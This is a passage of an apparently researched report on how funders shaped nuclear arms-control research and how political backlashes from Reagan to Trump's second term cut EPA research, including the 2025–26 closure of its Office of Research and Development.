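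MacArthur had a similar experience in 2002, when it offered to pay universities to employ scientists working on security if the universities would fund the posts afterwards. Cornell did create a new post this time, but many universities used the money for posts they already had. American programmes relied on bargains like these because they lacked the government support that peace research institutes had in several European countries.

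### From reducing arsenals to guarding material

In 1991, as the Soviet Union was breaking up, the most urgent nuclear question became what might happen to the thousands of warheads and the great deal of weapons material spread across its territory. Ashton Carter and colleagues studied this question at the Harvard centre that Ford had founded, with support from another large foundation, the Carnegie Corporation of New York. That November, Carnegie's president, David Hamburg, took part in a meeting at which Carter briefed Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar.

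Within weeks Congress had approved the Nunn–Lugar programme, which allowed the Pentagon to spend up to $400 million to help secure and destroy Soviet weapons. The foundations had spent a tiny amount by comparison, but they had paid for experts who had a proposal ready when senators needed one. There was no mass campaign. The senators were also acting on a fear that hawks and doves shared, which made it unusually easy for research to affect policy at that moment.

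Many researchers then moved from limiting arsenals to guarding material that could be used in new bombs. A terrorist group cannot build a nuclear weapon without highly enriched uranium or plutonium, which are the hardest parts to obtain. The Wilson Center's *Interview with Matthew Bunn* (2023) describes how Bunn, a Harvard specialist, made this move and came to stress the danger of nuclear terrorism. The subject seemed even more pressing after the attacks of September 2001. Benedict, who worked on these grants at MacArthur, wrote that terrorism and changes in American policy had led both donors and arms control experts to rethink their work.

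The new research was useful, but it left out much of what the freeze campaign had cared about. A country can secure its plutonium stores better without giving up any warheads. This probably made the research easier to fund, because donors could support it without opposing any government's nuclear policy.

The William and Flora Hewlett Foundation, which spent $24.7 million on nuclear security between 2008 and 2014, concluded that the field needed more campaigning. In ORS Impact's *The William and Flora Hewlett Foundation's Nuclear Security Initiative* (2015), an evaluation that Hewlett commissioned, people in the field complained that too much earlier grant money had gone to research. Hewlett paid for advocates, communications training, and meetings to coordinate the groups. ORS Impact credits these efforts with helping to secure the New START treaty in 2010. However, 22 of the 35 people it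 interviewed were Hewlett's grantees, advisers or staff, and so had some reason to judge the work favorably.

### MacArthur's "Big Bet"

The MacArthur Foundation made its largest commitment to weapons-usable material in 2015 with its Nuclear Challenges programme, one of several "Big Bets", which were large, time-limited attempts to transform a field. The foundation lists 228 grants and investments under the programme, worth $100.8 million. It hoped that the international system for controlling nuclear weapons would be more stable by 2025, and that by 2030 countries would have committed to a negotiated agreement on weapons-usable material. The eventual aim was to end production of this material and eliminate the stockpiles.

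ORS Impact, the firm that had evaluated Hewlett's programme, collected most of its evidence between May 2019 and June 2020. It found that grantees had produced many credible proposals, kept experts and officials from rival countries talking, and contributed to some modest policy changes. But it also found that the international system was considerably weaker than in 2015, partly because relations between countries had worsened and American leadership had weakened. ORS Impact concluded that there was "not a clear line of sight" to MacArthur's goals in the time allowed.

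The MacArthur Foundation told its grantees in 2021 that it would leave the field. It made a last round of 52 grants, worth $30 million, to bring in new people, challenge prevailing theories, study the risks of expanding nuclear power, and support the field's main organisations. A later evaluation on its website acknowledged that the programme had ended "at a sensitive moment", when nuclear risks were high.

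In Inside Philanthropy's *MacArthur's Big Bets Are Winding Down*, Daryl Kimball of the Arms Control Association said that people had been trying to end production of weapons material since the 1960s, and that it could be unrealistic to expect fundamental change in five or ten years. This is a fair objection to MacArthur's deadline. MacArthur also warned readers not to treat the evaluation as a judgment on its grantees or the wider field. Still, a foundation that could support many other causes can reasonably leave one if it sees no way to achieve its goals there.

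In Onderco's account, Ford, Jones and Hewlett had left for much the same reason. They wanted their grants to change policy and did not see enough change. If funders judge research this way, researchers are likely to lose their grants just when governments have stopped listening to them, even if their work is good and might be valuable to a later government.

Foundations might have been more patient if they had been surer of their past successes. Wallerstein noted that many analysts doubted private money had made much difference to the end of the Cold War. Arms Control Wonk's *The Gift of Giving* (2012) argues instead that nearly every big success in arms control began with outsiders who had grants, though it opens by warning readers about its conflicts of interest.

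### How much money did the field lose?

Estimates of the gap MacArthur left range from $5 million to $15 million a year, mostly because only some subtract new funding. *The Changing Landscape of Nuclear Security Philanthropy* (Toma, 2022) reports that private donors gave about $47 million a year to nuclear work between 2014 and 2020, with almost a third of it, about $15 million, coming from MacArthur. Longview Philanthropy, a newer funder, expected to give about $10 million a year, which would leave a gap of $5 million once MacArthur's last grants ended.

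Coefficient Giving's *Nuclear Weapons Policy* gives a lower estimate for the field, about $30 million a year, but it covers only several major American foundations. Annual totals also vary widely. *What will be the level of philanthropic funding for nuclear issues*, a question on a forecasting website, quotes totals of $83.7 million for 2018 and $27.2 million for 2021 from a database of peace and security grants. Some of that drop may come from late reporting, or from counting multi-year grants in the year they were awarded. Either way, a $5 million gap is small compared with the normal variation in the data.

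The loss was significant for some organisations. Toma's data show that MacArthur supported several that had few other major funders. Its grants were also long and flexible. John Tierney, who runs the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, told Inside Philanthropy that his organisation did not have to reapply every year. Tierney expected the organisation to remain stable without MacArthur, but Rachel Bronson of the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* said the withdrawal was disrupting the field.

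Comparable totals for 2025 and 2026 are hard to find, but the field's newest fund gives some idea of the shortage. In April 2025 Carnegie announced a consortium with Longview and other donors, which had $10.2 million to distribute over two years (Axios, *Carnegie consortium commits $10.2 million to decipher nuke risks*, 2025). That is about a third of what MacArthur used to give each year, and some of it comes from foundations that were already funding the field.

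The Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers received nearly 500 applications for its first round of grants. Carnegie Corporation of New York's *Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers Announces First Round of Grant Awards* (2026) lists the 12 successful projects, which received $5.44 million in total. Longview Philanthropy's *Nuclear Weapons Policy Fund* puts the value of promising proposals in that round at more than $68 million, so the consortium funded about 8 per cent of the work it considered promising. It held a second call in May 2026.

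Carnegie and Longview also make grants outside the consortium, so total private funding is probably still in the tens of millions of dollars a year. George Perkovich, who used to run the Jones Foundation's nuclear programme, estimated in the Wilson Center's *Interview with George Perkovich* (2023) that a single large environmental organisation probably had ten times as much money for climate work as the whole world's nuclear policy community had.

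### Did funders narrow the questions?

The clearest case of a funder changing a research question comes from Cornell. Judith Reppy and Catherine Kelleher ran a project, funded at first by Carnegie, on how the world might eliminate nuclear weapons, and edited a book on the subject in 2011. When they asked MacArthur to support further work in 2015, its staff told them to change the focus from nuclear disarmament to "Nuclear Stability at Low Numbers". They did, and MacArthur funded the new project.

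The new question was whether countries with only a few nuclear weapons each would be safe from one another. A small arsenal may be easier to destroy in a surprise attack, which could tempt both sides to strike first in a crisis. This matters for disarmament because countries would have small arsenals before they had none. But researchers can study it without asking how countries would give up their last weapons or stop anyone from rebuilding them. MacArthur had replaced the original question with a narrower one that raised less doubt about nuclear deterrence, the policy of preventing attack by threatening to retaliate.

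The Jones Foundation influenced research in the opposite direction. Perkovich recalled "a board that wanted to get rid of nuclear weapons", which he said was unusual. Its staff looked for talented people and proposed projects to them rather than waiting for applications. In Perkovich's words, they "invented a lot of projects". The field had only a few donors, so research on a question could depend on one sympathetic board. The Jones Foundation later dissolved.

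Like funders, some advocates chose narrower questions, and no foundation had to insist that they do so. In Columbia University's *Christopher Paine Oral History*, Paine recalls that in early 1986 he and others working with Representative Markey "carved out one component of the freeze" and concentrated on nuclear testing. This made tactical sense because a test ban was easier to explain and verify than a freeze on everything, but other parts of the freeze received less attention as a result.

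Abolition had been a marginal question in the university centres from the start, so the later decline of the freeze campaign can't explain why they neglected it. Ford's 1973 grants were for arms control, which then mostly meant negotiating limits on arsenals that both superpowers would keep. This fits Baumgartner and Jones's account, in which founders leave questions out of an institution's original mandate.

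The cause of abolition continued through an international coalition that helped bring about the 2017 Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which no nuclear-armed country has joined. Onderco and a colleague interviewed more than 40 people in the field and found them sharply divided. Those connected with the treaty were delighted with their achievement, while many in the United States and western Europe were disappointed as the agreements they had worked for collapsed.

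Conservatives have a different complaint about the foundations. Philanthropy Roundtable's *Making Philanthropy Safe for the World* accuses them of funding a "highly politicized agenda" built on arms control and international law. This complaint and the one from the left can both be true, because a foundation can prefer treaties to military superiority and still regard abolition as unrealistic.

Newer donors had other preferences. The foundations of Charles and David Koch, libertarian industrialists who were suspicious of American wars abroad, gave about $25 million to university centres on international security between 2015 and 2019. Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) accepted $3.7 million in 2017. Steven Miller, who directed a security programme at Harvard, argued that the money would otherwise go to less competent or less scrupulous scholars. Reppy and her colleagues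 at Cornell refused to seek a grant, partly because the Koch foundation had a reputation for attaching political conditions.

### Money from governments and weapons makers

In *No such thing as a free donation?* (2022), Kjølv Egeland and Benoît Pelopidas investigated donors with a direct interest in keeping nuclear weapons. They took the 40 highest-ranked foreign policy think tanks and the 40 highest-ranked defence think tanks from a 2017 index. Many appeared in both lists, which left 53. They excluded seven that published too little about their funding and one that worked only on corruption and transparency.

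They then searched the websites and annual reports of the remaining 45 think tanks for donations from companies that help make or maintain nuclear weapons systems and from governments that rely on nuclear deterrence. They found company donations at 58 per cent of the think tanks, government donations at 91 per cent, and both at 56 per cent. Lockheed Martin gave to 14 of them, more than any other company.

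Egeland and Pelopidas say that every think tank in the sample took money from at least one of these sources, but their percentages give a total of 93 per cent (58 + 91 − 56), or 42 of the 45. The other three may be among the nine that were formally linked to governments. The study's very broad definition of an interested government matters more. It covers 39 countries, including every member of NATO, so a small grant from the Norwegian foreign ministry counts the same as a large one from a missile manufacturer.

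Donor lists can't show that money changed anyone's conclusions. Responsible Statecraft (2021), in an article on a similar study, conceded that nobody knew how such donations had affected think tanks' work. Egeland and Pelopidas interviewed nine current or former think tank analysts and four people who had managed grants. One analyst described a project that ended after its main donor applied pressure. Another had worked at a think tank that closed when a government allied with a nuclear power withdrew its funding. Direct censorship was rare, but all but one or two of the analysts admitted to censoring themselves.

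The strongest evidence came from donors, who had little to gain by exaggerating their influence to critics. A former grant manager at the foreign ministry of one such allied country said the ministry had promoted cautious, "step-by-step" thinking about arms control and tried to avoid the 2017 ban treaty. A manager at a weapons company hoped that grants would make recipients think twice before contradicting the company's interests.

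Thirteen interviews, some arranged through earlier interviewees, can show that these things happen but not how often. Egeland and Pelopidas claim only that their evidence makes the influence of money plausible. They did not compare the think tanks' publications with those of institutions that refuse such money, such as the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. Their interviewees disagreed about whether having several donors protects a researcher or leads to bland conclusions that offend no donor.

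Responsible Statecraft's *New study reveals rampant conflicts of interest at think tanks* (2023) nevertheless treated the study as confirmation of serious bias. The magazine has its own stake in the argument, because its publisher, the Quincy Institute, was founded to oppose American military intervention, with money from Koch and the liberal financier George Soros.

Egeland and Pelopidas, in *Nuclear weapons stakeholders threaten independent analysis*, worry more about the make-up of the field as a whole. A think tank analyst may sincerely support deterrence, yet owe the job to a donor who would not have paid for a critic. This is harder to detect than censorship because nobody has to alter the analyst's work. It also makes foundation money more important, because without that money the remaining funders of policy research are more likely to be governments and weapons companies.

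Such funders can also keep a scientific question unanswered. Egeland and Pelopidas cite historical research on nuclear winter, the theory that smoke from burning cities would block sunlight and ruin harvests around the world. In the 1980s, when scientists were still arguing over how severe the effect would be, NATO administrators removed the subject from the list of research they would sponsor because they did not want to give the idea more publicity.

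Some of these questions have new funders. The consortium's first grants in 2026 included $491,000 for the University of Wisconsin–Madison to model the effects of nuclear war. But its two largest grants went to the Atlantic Council and New America for projects on improving deterrence and on what to do after it fails. None of the 12 project titles mentions abolition or cuts in existing arsenals. Research on verification has continued and now extends to space, with $600,000 for MIT to study whether anyone could check that countries are obeying the Outer Space Treaty, which bans nuclear weapons in orbit.

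## What did successive political backlashes do to environmental research in the United States?

Environmental scientists had more security than most arms control researchers. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which President Nixon created in 1970, ran its own laboratories with annual funding from Congress, and its regulators needed scientific evidence to defend their rules in court. But the agency is part of the executive branch, so a president who opposes regulation can choose its leaders.

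EPA did most of its research through its Office of Research and Development (ORD). According to the National Research Council's *Research Management at EPA* (2000), ORD had 1,976 staff and $559 million in 1999, and spent more than half of that money outside the agency, for example on grants and contracts. Over the previous 20 years, ORD had generally received about 7 per cent of EPA's budget. Much of the rest went to states and cities, partly to build sewage works. A government could therefore halve ORD's funding with little effect on EPA's total budget, or cut the total heavily without reducing research.

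During five periods, opponents of regulation tried to shrink EPA or its work. Agency-wide budget changes are not adjusted for inflation.

| Period | Proposed for EPA | Result for the whole agency | Result for research | What came back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1981–83 | 28% cut for 1982 | Budget down 21%, staff down 26% | Money down 49% in two years | Staff in full by 1990, budget in part |
| 1995–96 | Cut of about a third | Budget and staff down about 2% | ORD survived, but Congress closed its own Office of Technology Assessment | The Office never reopened |
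| 2001–08 | Small cuts in most years | Budget down 5%, staff down 4% | Money rose, then fell | Closed EPA libraries reopened |
| 2017–20 | Cuts averaging 30% | Budget up about 11%, staff down 7% | Money down 23%, ORD staff down 14% | Agency staff, by 2025 |
| 2025–26 | 54% cut for 2026 | Budget down 3%, staff down 24% | ORD closed | Nothing by late 2026 |

### Anne Gorsuch's EPA

Ronald Reagan argued in the 1980 campaign that the country had its pollution under control and that regulators had overreached. As president he wanted to give the states more responsibility and make agencies justify the cost of their rules. In February 1981 he ordered a cost-benefit analysis of every major regulation, supervised by the White House budget office.

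Anne Gorsuch, a telephone company lawyer and former Colorado legislator, took over EPA that May. She got the job partly by responding well when the budget director asked whether EPA could shrink by half, according to *The EPA Under Siege* (Sellers, Dillon and colleagues, 2017), a history by academics alarmed at Donald Trump's plans for the agency. At an early meeting she told the staff that they would do more with less, and "with fewer of you".

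The administration had already cut about $1 billion from the 1981 budget, 97 per cent of it from grants for sewage treatment. Gorsuch then proposed to cut the next budget by 28 per cent, including a 40 per cent cut in research funds. The White House budget office wanted a total cut nearly twice as large.

Between 1980 and 1983 the EPA's budget fell from $4.66 billion to $3.68 billion, a cut of 21 per cent in cash and 35.5 per cent after inflation. The cash loss was about the same size as the early cut to sewage grants, so the agency's total is a poor guide to what happened to science. Research and development funding fell much more, to 51 per cent of its previous level within two years.

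Sellers and colleagues report that EPA as a whole lost 26 per cent of its staff. EPA's own records show a smaller fall in full-time posts, from about 13,100 in 1980 to 10,800 in 1983, or 17 per cent. The two figures probably cover different kinds of employee or start from different dates.

A scandal that had little to do with research stopped Gorsuch. In September 1981 EPA employees passed the budget plans to Bill Drayton, who had run the agency's planning and budget under President Carter, and he took them to the *New York Times*. Drayton later led Save EPA, a group of nearly 600 former employees that also sent leaked documents to Congress. House committees chaired by Democrats began to investigate whether EPA was making lenient deals with polluters through Superfund, its programme for cleaning up toxic waste. The agency refused to hand over documents, even under subpoena, and in December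 1982 the House held Gorsuch in contempt, with 55 Republicans voting in favour.

Gorsuch resigned in March 1983, and 21 other political appointees left. Rita Lavelle, who had run Superfund, went to prison for lying to Congress. Reagan brought back William Ruckelshaus, EPA's first administrator, to repair the agency. Ruckelshaus later recalled that large companies had also pressed for a change of course, because they preferred stable rules to loose ones that a later government might suddenly tighten.

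The attack helped environmental advocates. Polls showed growing support for pollution control, and their groups gained members and money. The Sierra Club, one of the largest, roughly doubled its membership between 1980 and 1983. EPA's staff passed its 1980 level later in the decade, but its budget only partly recovered. Even so, historian Richard Andrews, quoted by Sellers and colleagues, thought the damage to the agency was "deep and lasting".

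### The Congress elected in 1994

In November 1994 Republicans won both houses of Congress for the first time in 40 years. They had promised to balance the budget and relieve businesses of regulation. This time the threat to EPA came from Congress, and the Democratic president, Bill Clinton, opposed it.

In July 1995 the House considered a spending bill that would have cut EPA's budget by about a third. The bill also had 17 riders, or added policy clauses, to stop the agency from enforcing various rules. Moderate Republicans led by Sherwood Boehlert joined Democrats to strike the riders by 212 votes to 206, but the House restored them three days later on a tied vote. Clinton vetoed the final bill that December, and parts of the government shut down while he and Congress argued.

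Congress and President Clinton reached a budget settlement in April 1996 that dropped most of the riders and gave EPA about $6.5 billion. That was roughly 2 per cent less than in 1995, according to the agency's budget history, though the cut was larger when measured against the amount Congress had originally approved for 1995. Environmental groups did not see a membership surge like that of the Gorsuch years, but public support still mattered. Linda DiVall, a Republican pollster, warned the party in early 1996 that 55 per cent of its own voters did not trust it to protect the environment.

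The Office of Technology Assessment, a smaller institution, had no veto to protect it. It began work in 1974 and gave members of Congress detailed reports on technical questions, including pollution, energy, medicine and weapons. It had a budget of about $22 million and fewer than 200 staff. Its new opponents said that its reports took too long and that members could get advice from the National Academies or Congress's other research services. They also wanted to cut Congress's own spending before asking others to make sacrifices. Some Republicans still resented the office's sceptical reports on Reagan's missile defence programme. Amo Houghton, a Republican from New York, led an attempt to save it, but Congress stopped its funding and it closed in September 1995.

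Congress never repealed the law that created the Office of Technology Assessment, so the office is still authorised three decades after it lost its staff. The law did not require anyone to consult the office's reports, so after it closed, even members of Congress who wanted such reports could vote without them. In 2019 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, set up a team that now does some of the same work.

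Congress treated another research body, the National Biological Survey, less harshly. The Interior Department had created it in 1993 to record the country's plants and animals, and some landowners feared that it would find protected species on their property. In 1996 Congress moved the survey's scientists into the US Geological Survey, an older agency with fewer opponents, where they continued much of the work.

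### The George W. Bush years

President George W. Bush relied less on deep budget cuts. EPA's budget fell about 5 per cent before adjusting for inflation, from $7.8 billion in 2001 to $7.5 billion in 2008, and its staff shrank by about 4 per cent. The budget of its Office of Research and Development grew during Bush's first term and fell in the second. In 2006 EPA closed several of its research libraries to save about $2 million a year, but Congress ordered the agency to restore the service, and the libraries reopened in 2008.

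The bigger dispute was over what the government did with scientific results. The administration said it opposed limits on greenhouse gases because the science was uncertain and limits would harm the economy. A White House official, Philip Cooney, edited government reports on climate to stress the uncertainty. Cooney, a former oil industry lobbyist, resigned in 2005 after a leak exposed the edits.

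In 2007 the Supreme Court ruled in *Massachusetts v. EPA* that greenhouse gases were air pollutants under the Clean Air Act. EPA therefore had to decide, on the evidence, whether greenhouse gases from new vehicles endangered public health or welfare. Its staff concluded that they did and emailed their finding to the White House in December 2007, but officials declined to open the message. Their refusal delayed the decision until President Bush left office, but EPA was still legally required to make one, and it issued the finding under President Obama in December 2009.

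Public support for environmental protection weakened under Bush. When Gallup asked Americans whether they would put the environment first even if economic growth suffered, about two-thirds said yes in 2000, but fewer than half did in 2003 and 2008. Several large environmental groups still gained members over these years.

### Trump's first term

By the time President Trump took office in 2017, ORD had already lost much of its purchasing power. Its budget was $483 million, down from $559 million in 1999 (about $820 million in 2017 prices). That was a real cut of roughly 40 per cent over 18 years, under presidents of both parties. ORD's share of EPA's budget also fell, from 7 per cent to nearer 6. Most of those years had no purge or scandal to prompt a campaign to restore the money.

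Trump's first budget proposal would have cut EPA's funding by 31 per cent and abolished about 3,200 of its 15,000 posts. It would have cut the agency's Office of Research and Development to $250 million, according to Scientific American's *Science under Siege*. The administrator, Scott Pruitt, wanted to return the agency to what he considered its basic work and reduce the burden on industry. Congress, with Republicans in control of both houses, cut EPA's funding by only 1 per cent for the rest of that fiscal year.

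Sellers, Sullivan and colleagues found in *An Embattled Landscape, Part 2b* that the proposed cuts to EPA averaged 29.7 per cent over four years. The proposed cuts averaged 9.8 per cent for the National Science Foundation and 12 per cent for the National Institutes of Health, which mostly fund research and do not regulate. EPA's link to regulation meant that someone was obliged to use its scientists' work, but it also made those scientists a target.

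Congress repeatedly refused the proposals, and EPA's total budget rose from about $8.1 billion in 2016 to $9.1 billion in 2020. But Sellers and colleagues calculate from agency documents that EPA's research budget fell by 23.4 per cent between 2016 and 2019. Funding for research on safer chemicals fell by 35.6 per cent, and funding for research on air and energy fell by 22.5 per cent. The agency's total staff fell by 7.4 per cent, and the staff of its Office of Research and Development fell by 13.8 per cent.

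The administration dismissed few of these people. Many of EPA's scientists were near retirement, and political appointees encouraged them to leave with early buyouts, then delayed hiring replacements. Congress sets the agency's budget but can't easily force its managers to fill vacancies.

Pruitt also tried to change who advised EPA and what evidence it could use. In October 2017 he barred scientists with EPA grants from its advisory boards, on the grounds that the money might bias them, but did not bar scientists with industry funding. In 2018 he proposed that the agency ignore studies whose underlying data were not public. He presented this as transparency, but studies of pollution and health often use private medical records. Pruitt resigned in July 2018 during investigations into his spending and ethics, and his deputy, the former coal lobbyist Andrew Wheeler, continued most of his programme.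 Federal courts struck down the ban on grant holders in 2020 and the data rule in early 2021.

As in Gorsuch's time, hostility brought environmental groups new donors. The share of Americans who put the environment first in Gallup's poll rose from 57 per cent in 2018 to 65 per cent in 2019. The Biden administration then resumed hiring, and EPA had 16,155 employees by January 2025 (Roberts, 2025, *Trump’s EPA Cuts Nearly 4,000 Jobs, Saves Taxpayers $750 Million*). ORD had 1,540 positions, still 22 per cent fewer than its staff in 1999.

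### How EPA closed its research office

In February 2025, early in his second term, Trump signed an executive order telling agencies to plan large layoffs. According to PBS's *EPA eliminates research and development office as it begins thousands of layoffs*, Democratic staff on the House science committee reviewed documents early that year showing that EPA might lay off up to 1,155 of ORD's scientists. The White House also asked Congress to cut EPA's 2026 budget by 54 per cent, including $235 million from ORD.

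Unions, cities and non-profit groups sued over the order, and in May a federal judge in California stopped the layoffs. On 8 July the Supreme Court lifted that injunction while the case continued. It thought the government was likely to show that the order was lawful, but the ABA Journal reported that the justices expressed "no view on the legality" of any particular agency's plan. Justice Sonia Sotomayor agreed with lifting the injunction because the lower court could still examine those plans.

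Ten days later EPA announced that it would eliminate ORD. It said the wider restructuring would save $748.8 million and cut the agency's staff to 12,448. The saving was larger than ORD's annual budget, so it must have included departures from other parts of EPA. The administrator, Lee Zeldin, planned to move some scientists into the offices that regulate air, water and chemicals, and others into a new Office of Applied Science and Environmental Solutions (OASES), which would report to his office.

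EPA said this would bring science closer to the decisions that depend on it, an argument with a long history. The National Research Council found in 2000 that regulatory officials often wanted more quick, practical help from ORD, and that other EPA offices were already doing a good deal of poorly coordinated scientific work. EPA also pointed to delays in its reviews of pesticides and new chemicals. The law gives it 90 days to review a new chemical, but the agency said hundreds had waited far longer.

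*EPA's Office of Research and Development* (Aidala and Bursick, 2025) describes two other motives among supporters: cutting the cost of government and reining in the "administrative state". Chemical companies also objected to ORD, which ran IRIS, a programme that assesses chemical hazards. Project 2025, conservative groups' plan for a second Trump term, had also recommended changes to the office.

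Critics saw an attempt to stop the research that leads to regulation. Chris Frey, who led ORD under Biden, said in *EPA research cuts stoke fears over scientific independence* (Reilly, 2025) that putting the new office under the administrator would mix research with political goals. The National Research Council had called a related proposal, to eliminate ORD or move its work out of EPA, "destructive". It expected the harm to grow as the agency lost the ability to understand new research. Zeldin's plan kept scientists inside the agency, so the warning applies only in part, to the loss of the many scientists who left.

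EPA began the reorganisation in September 2025 and opened OASES in October. In February, *EPA to formally shutter research branch* (Borst, 2026) reported that ORD would close and its remaining staff would be reassigned in March. The last 124 people received their reassignment notices in April, and 35 of them would have to move elsewhere in the country to keep their jobs.

Some of those reassignments made little use of the scientists' training. Friedman (2026) reports in *How the Trump Administration Ended Independent Science at the E.P.A* that the agency sent a doctor who specialised in lung health to a finance office and an epidemiologist to issue hazardous waste permits. Friedman's figure of 124 remaining researchers covers only ORD, and EPA as a whole still employed several hundred former ORD staff.

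We can estimate where they went. Bogardus (2026), in *Where the 'Fork' took a bite out of EPA*, found that 456 ORD employees accepted an offer to resign in return for several months' pay, more than in any other EPA office. OASES was due to have about 500 staff. Together with the last 124, these groups account for around 1,080 of the original 1,540 positions. The other 460 or so were vacant, or belonged to people who had moved to regulatory offices or left in other ways. About 75 scientists had moved to the air office alone by the end of July 2025.

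EPA as a whole had 12,849 employees at the end of January 2026, its lowest number since the 1980s. Inside Climate News' *EPA Hits 40-Year Lows in Staffing* uses federal personnel data to calculate a loss of 24 per cent over the previous year. The loss would be about 20 per cent if measured from EPA's own starting figure of 16,155.

### Why the old defences failed

Congress resisted the closure of ORD much as it had resisted Trump's earlier budgets. In July 2025 the Republican-led Senate Appropriations Committee said it was "appalled" and told EPA to halt the closure. But it did so in a report accompanying a draft bill, which does not have the force of law. The spending act passed in January 2026 cut EPA's budget by only about 3 per cent. It also directed the agency to keep enough staff to meet its legal obligations, which include maintaining a separate research and development programme under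 a 1981 law.

By then most of the staff had left. Many had stopped work in July and stayed on the payroll until they retired at the end of December. Congress's control of appropriations had protected ORD from cuts that required legislation, but this time the administration removed the staff first and could leave their posts empty whatever Congress voted. Managers had always been able to choose whether to hire, even when Congress had appropriated the money, and Pruitt's appointees had used that discretion to reduce the staff more slowly.

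The 1981 law might have been a stronger defence because it appears to require something very like ORD, but EPA can argue that OASES satisfies it. Someone with a right to sue would have to persuade a court that OASES is not a separate research programme, and winning years later would not bring back people who had retired.

Exposing a scandal on the scale of Gorsuch's would require investigators with the power to compel evidence. In 1982 Democrats chaired the House committees and could issue subpoenas. In October 2026 Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, complained that EPA had not produced "a single responsive document" in reply to requests going back to January 2025 (House Committee on Science, Space and Technology, *Lofgren Demands Answers to Outstanding Oversight Requests*, 2026). As a member of the minority party, Lofgren could not issue a subpoena alone.

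Some Republicans also expressed unease, though in milder terms. At a hearing in June 2026, Scott Franklin, the Republican chairman of the House subcommittee on the environment, warned EPA against "stretching scientific capacity too thin" (Bogardus 2026, *Democrats use hearing to slam new EPA science office*). The agency sent a career scientist rather than a political appointee to answer questions.

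The advocates' organisations also did not grow as they had under Gorsuch. EPA employees and their supporters held rallies, and some signed a public declaration of dissent. But the *New York Times* reported in late 2025 that the Sierra Club had lost about 60 per cent of the four million members and supporters it counted in 2019. Much of that loss came before Trump returned to office, so it was not a response to the cuts, but it left the best-known environmental group weaker when the cuts came.

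Rebuilding will be harder than it was in 1983, when EPA still had its research office and Ruckelshaus could restore its budget. A future administrator who wants a research office will have to recreate it. The employees who left EPA at the end of 2025 had a median of 30.3 years' service, compared with 10.8 years for those who stayed. Some equipment may also be lost. EPA closed a laboratory in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, where volunteers breathed measured amounts of polluted air. It said the laboratory's work would move to another site, but Jennifer Orme-Zavaleta, a former senior ORD scientist, told Reilly that the large chambers could not be moved.

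EPA still does research. *Science Is 'Alive and Well' at This Trump Admin Agency* (Arcand, 2026), an article in a conservative outlet, reports that in June 2026 the agency was citing its work on microplastics and PFAS, a large family of long-lasting industrial chemicals, as proof that its science was thriving. But some ORD scientists who had developed ways to detect PFAS had moved to reviewing new chemicals, and several members of a team that had found a faster way to assess PFAS health risks had left.

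New research at OASES must also match the administration's priorities and have the support of political leaders, according to internal memos that Bogardus and Borst (2026) obtained for *EPA sets ‘no surprises’ science policy, reassigns researchers*. An EPA spokesperson said the new procedures would help scientists work more closely with regulators. Frey objected that political approval had become the main condition for starting a project. Orme-Zavaleta thought the rules for clearing finished work were similar to ORD's, but worried that case-by-case approval would replace multiyear research plans.

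### The finding that greenhouse gases endanger health

While it was closing ORD, the administration was also trying to remove one of the main legal reasons for EPA to consult climate science. The Clean Air Act requires EPA to set standards for pollution from new vehicles if the agency's administrator judges that the pollution may endanger public health or welfare. EPA made that judgment about greenhouse gases in its 2009 endangerment finding. Without the finding, EPA has no duty to limit greenhouse gas emissions from vehicles, however strong the evidence of harm.

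EPA left the endangerment finding in place throughout Trump's first term. Overturning it would have required the agency to defend a rejection of mainstream climate science in court. When EPA proposed to rescind the finding in July 2025, it relied partly on a draft report by five scientists and economists who doubted that warming was as dangerous as most of their colleagues believed. But its main argument was legal. EPA said that the part of the Clean Air Act behind the finding covered only pollution that harms people through local or regional exposure, and that Congress had never clearly authorised it to regulate the global climate.

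EPA rescinded the endangerment finding on 12 February 2026. States and environmental groups challenged the decision in the federal appeals court in Washington. In a motion quoted by Menton (2026), in *D.C. Circuit Endangerment Finding Litigation*, the challengers say that EPA stopped relying on the sceptics' report in the final rule. They say it instead used a new analysis, which the public had not seen, to show that limits on vehicles would be "futile". In July they asked the court to pause the case for 30 days so that EPA could redo this work. Menton, who opposes the finding, calls the motion a delaying tactic.

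Courts have often stopped agencies that changed their evidence without letting the public comment, so the challengers' complaint about the new analysis might force EPA to repeat part of the process. But a court could reject the futility argument and still accept the legal one, in which case the quality of the climate science would not matter. The case was still pending on 19 November 2026, according to *GHG Emission Standards Face Federal Court Tests* (Jones, 2026). In the same court, other challengers were contesting EPA's partial repeal of carbon limits for power plants.

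The Supreme Court may eventually have to decide how much of its 2007 ruling still stands. For 40 years courts generally accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute, under a rule from a 1984 case about Reagan's EPA. The Supreme Court abandoned that rule in 2024, so judges need not defer to EPA's new reading of the Clean Air Act, or to a later administration's return to the old one. If the courts rule that the Act never covered greenhouse gases from vehicles, a new president could hire climate scientists again but would need Congress to give EPA the power to act on their findings.

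## Did environmental science narrow to questions that regulators could use?

EPA's duties over toxic chemicals had given it a reason to employ toxicologists since the 1970s, just as the endangerment finding gave it a reason to consult climate scientists. Regulators mostly wanted to know how much harm a given exposure would do. EPA usually estimated this through quantitative risk assessment, which calculates harm from the dose people receive and the response expected at that dose.

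### Why regulators wanted a number

In the 1940s most toxicologists believed that every substance had a threshold, a dose below which it did no harm. In the early 1950s two scientists at the Food and Drug Administration turned this belief into a rule for pesticide residues and food additives. The National Research Council's *Science and Judgment in Risk Assessment* (1994) explains that they took a dose that had no observed effect on animals and divided it by 100. One factor of ten allowed for people being more sensitive than laboratory animals, and the other for some people being more sensitive than average. If rats could take 5 milligrams per kilogram of body weight a day without harm, the limit for people would be 0.05 milligrams per kilogram. The rule gave no estimate of how many people would fall ill if they exceeded the limit.

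Chemicals that cause cancer did not fit this scheme, because even one molecule might add slightly to the risk. If so, only zero exposure would be completely safe. EPA could not eliminate hundreds of widespread pollutants, so it had to decide how much risk to accept.

In 1976 an appeals court ruled that EPA could act without scientific certainty (Jasanoff (1992), in *Science, Politics, and the Renegotiation of Expertise at EPA*). But in 1980 the Supreme Court threw out a limit on benzene in workplaces because the government had not shown that the existing risk was significant. That case concerned a different agency, but it gave every health regulator a reason to estimate risk.

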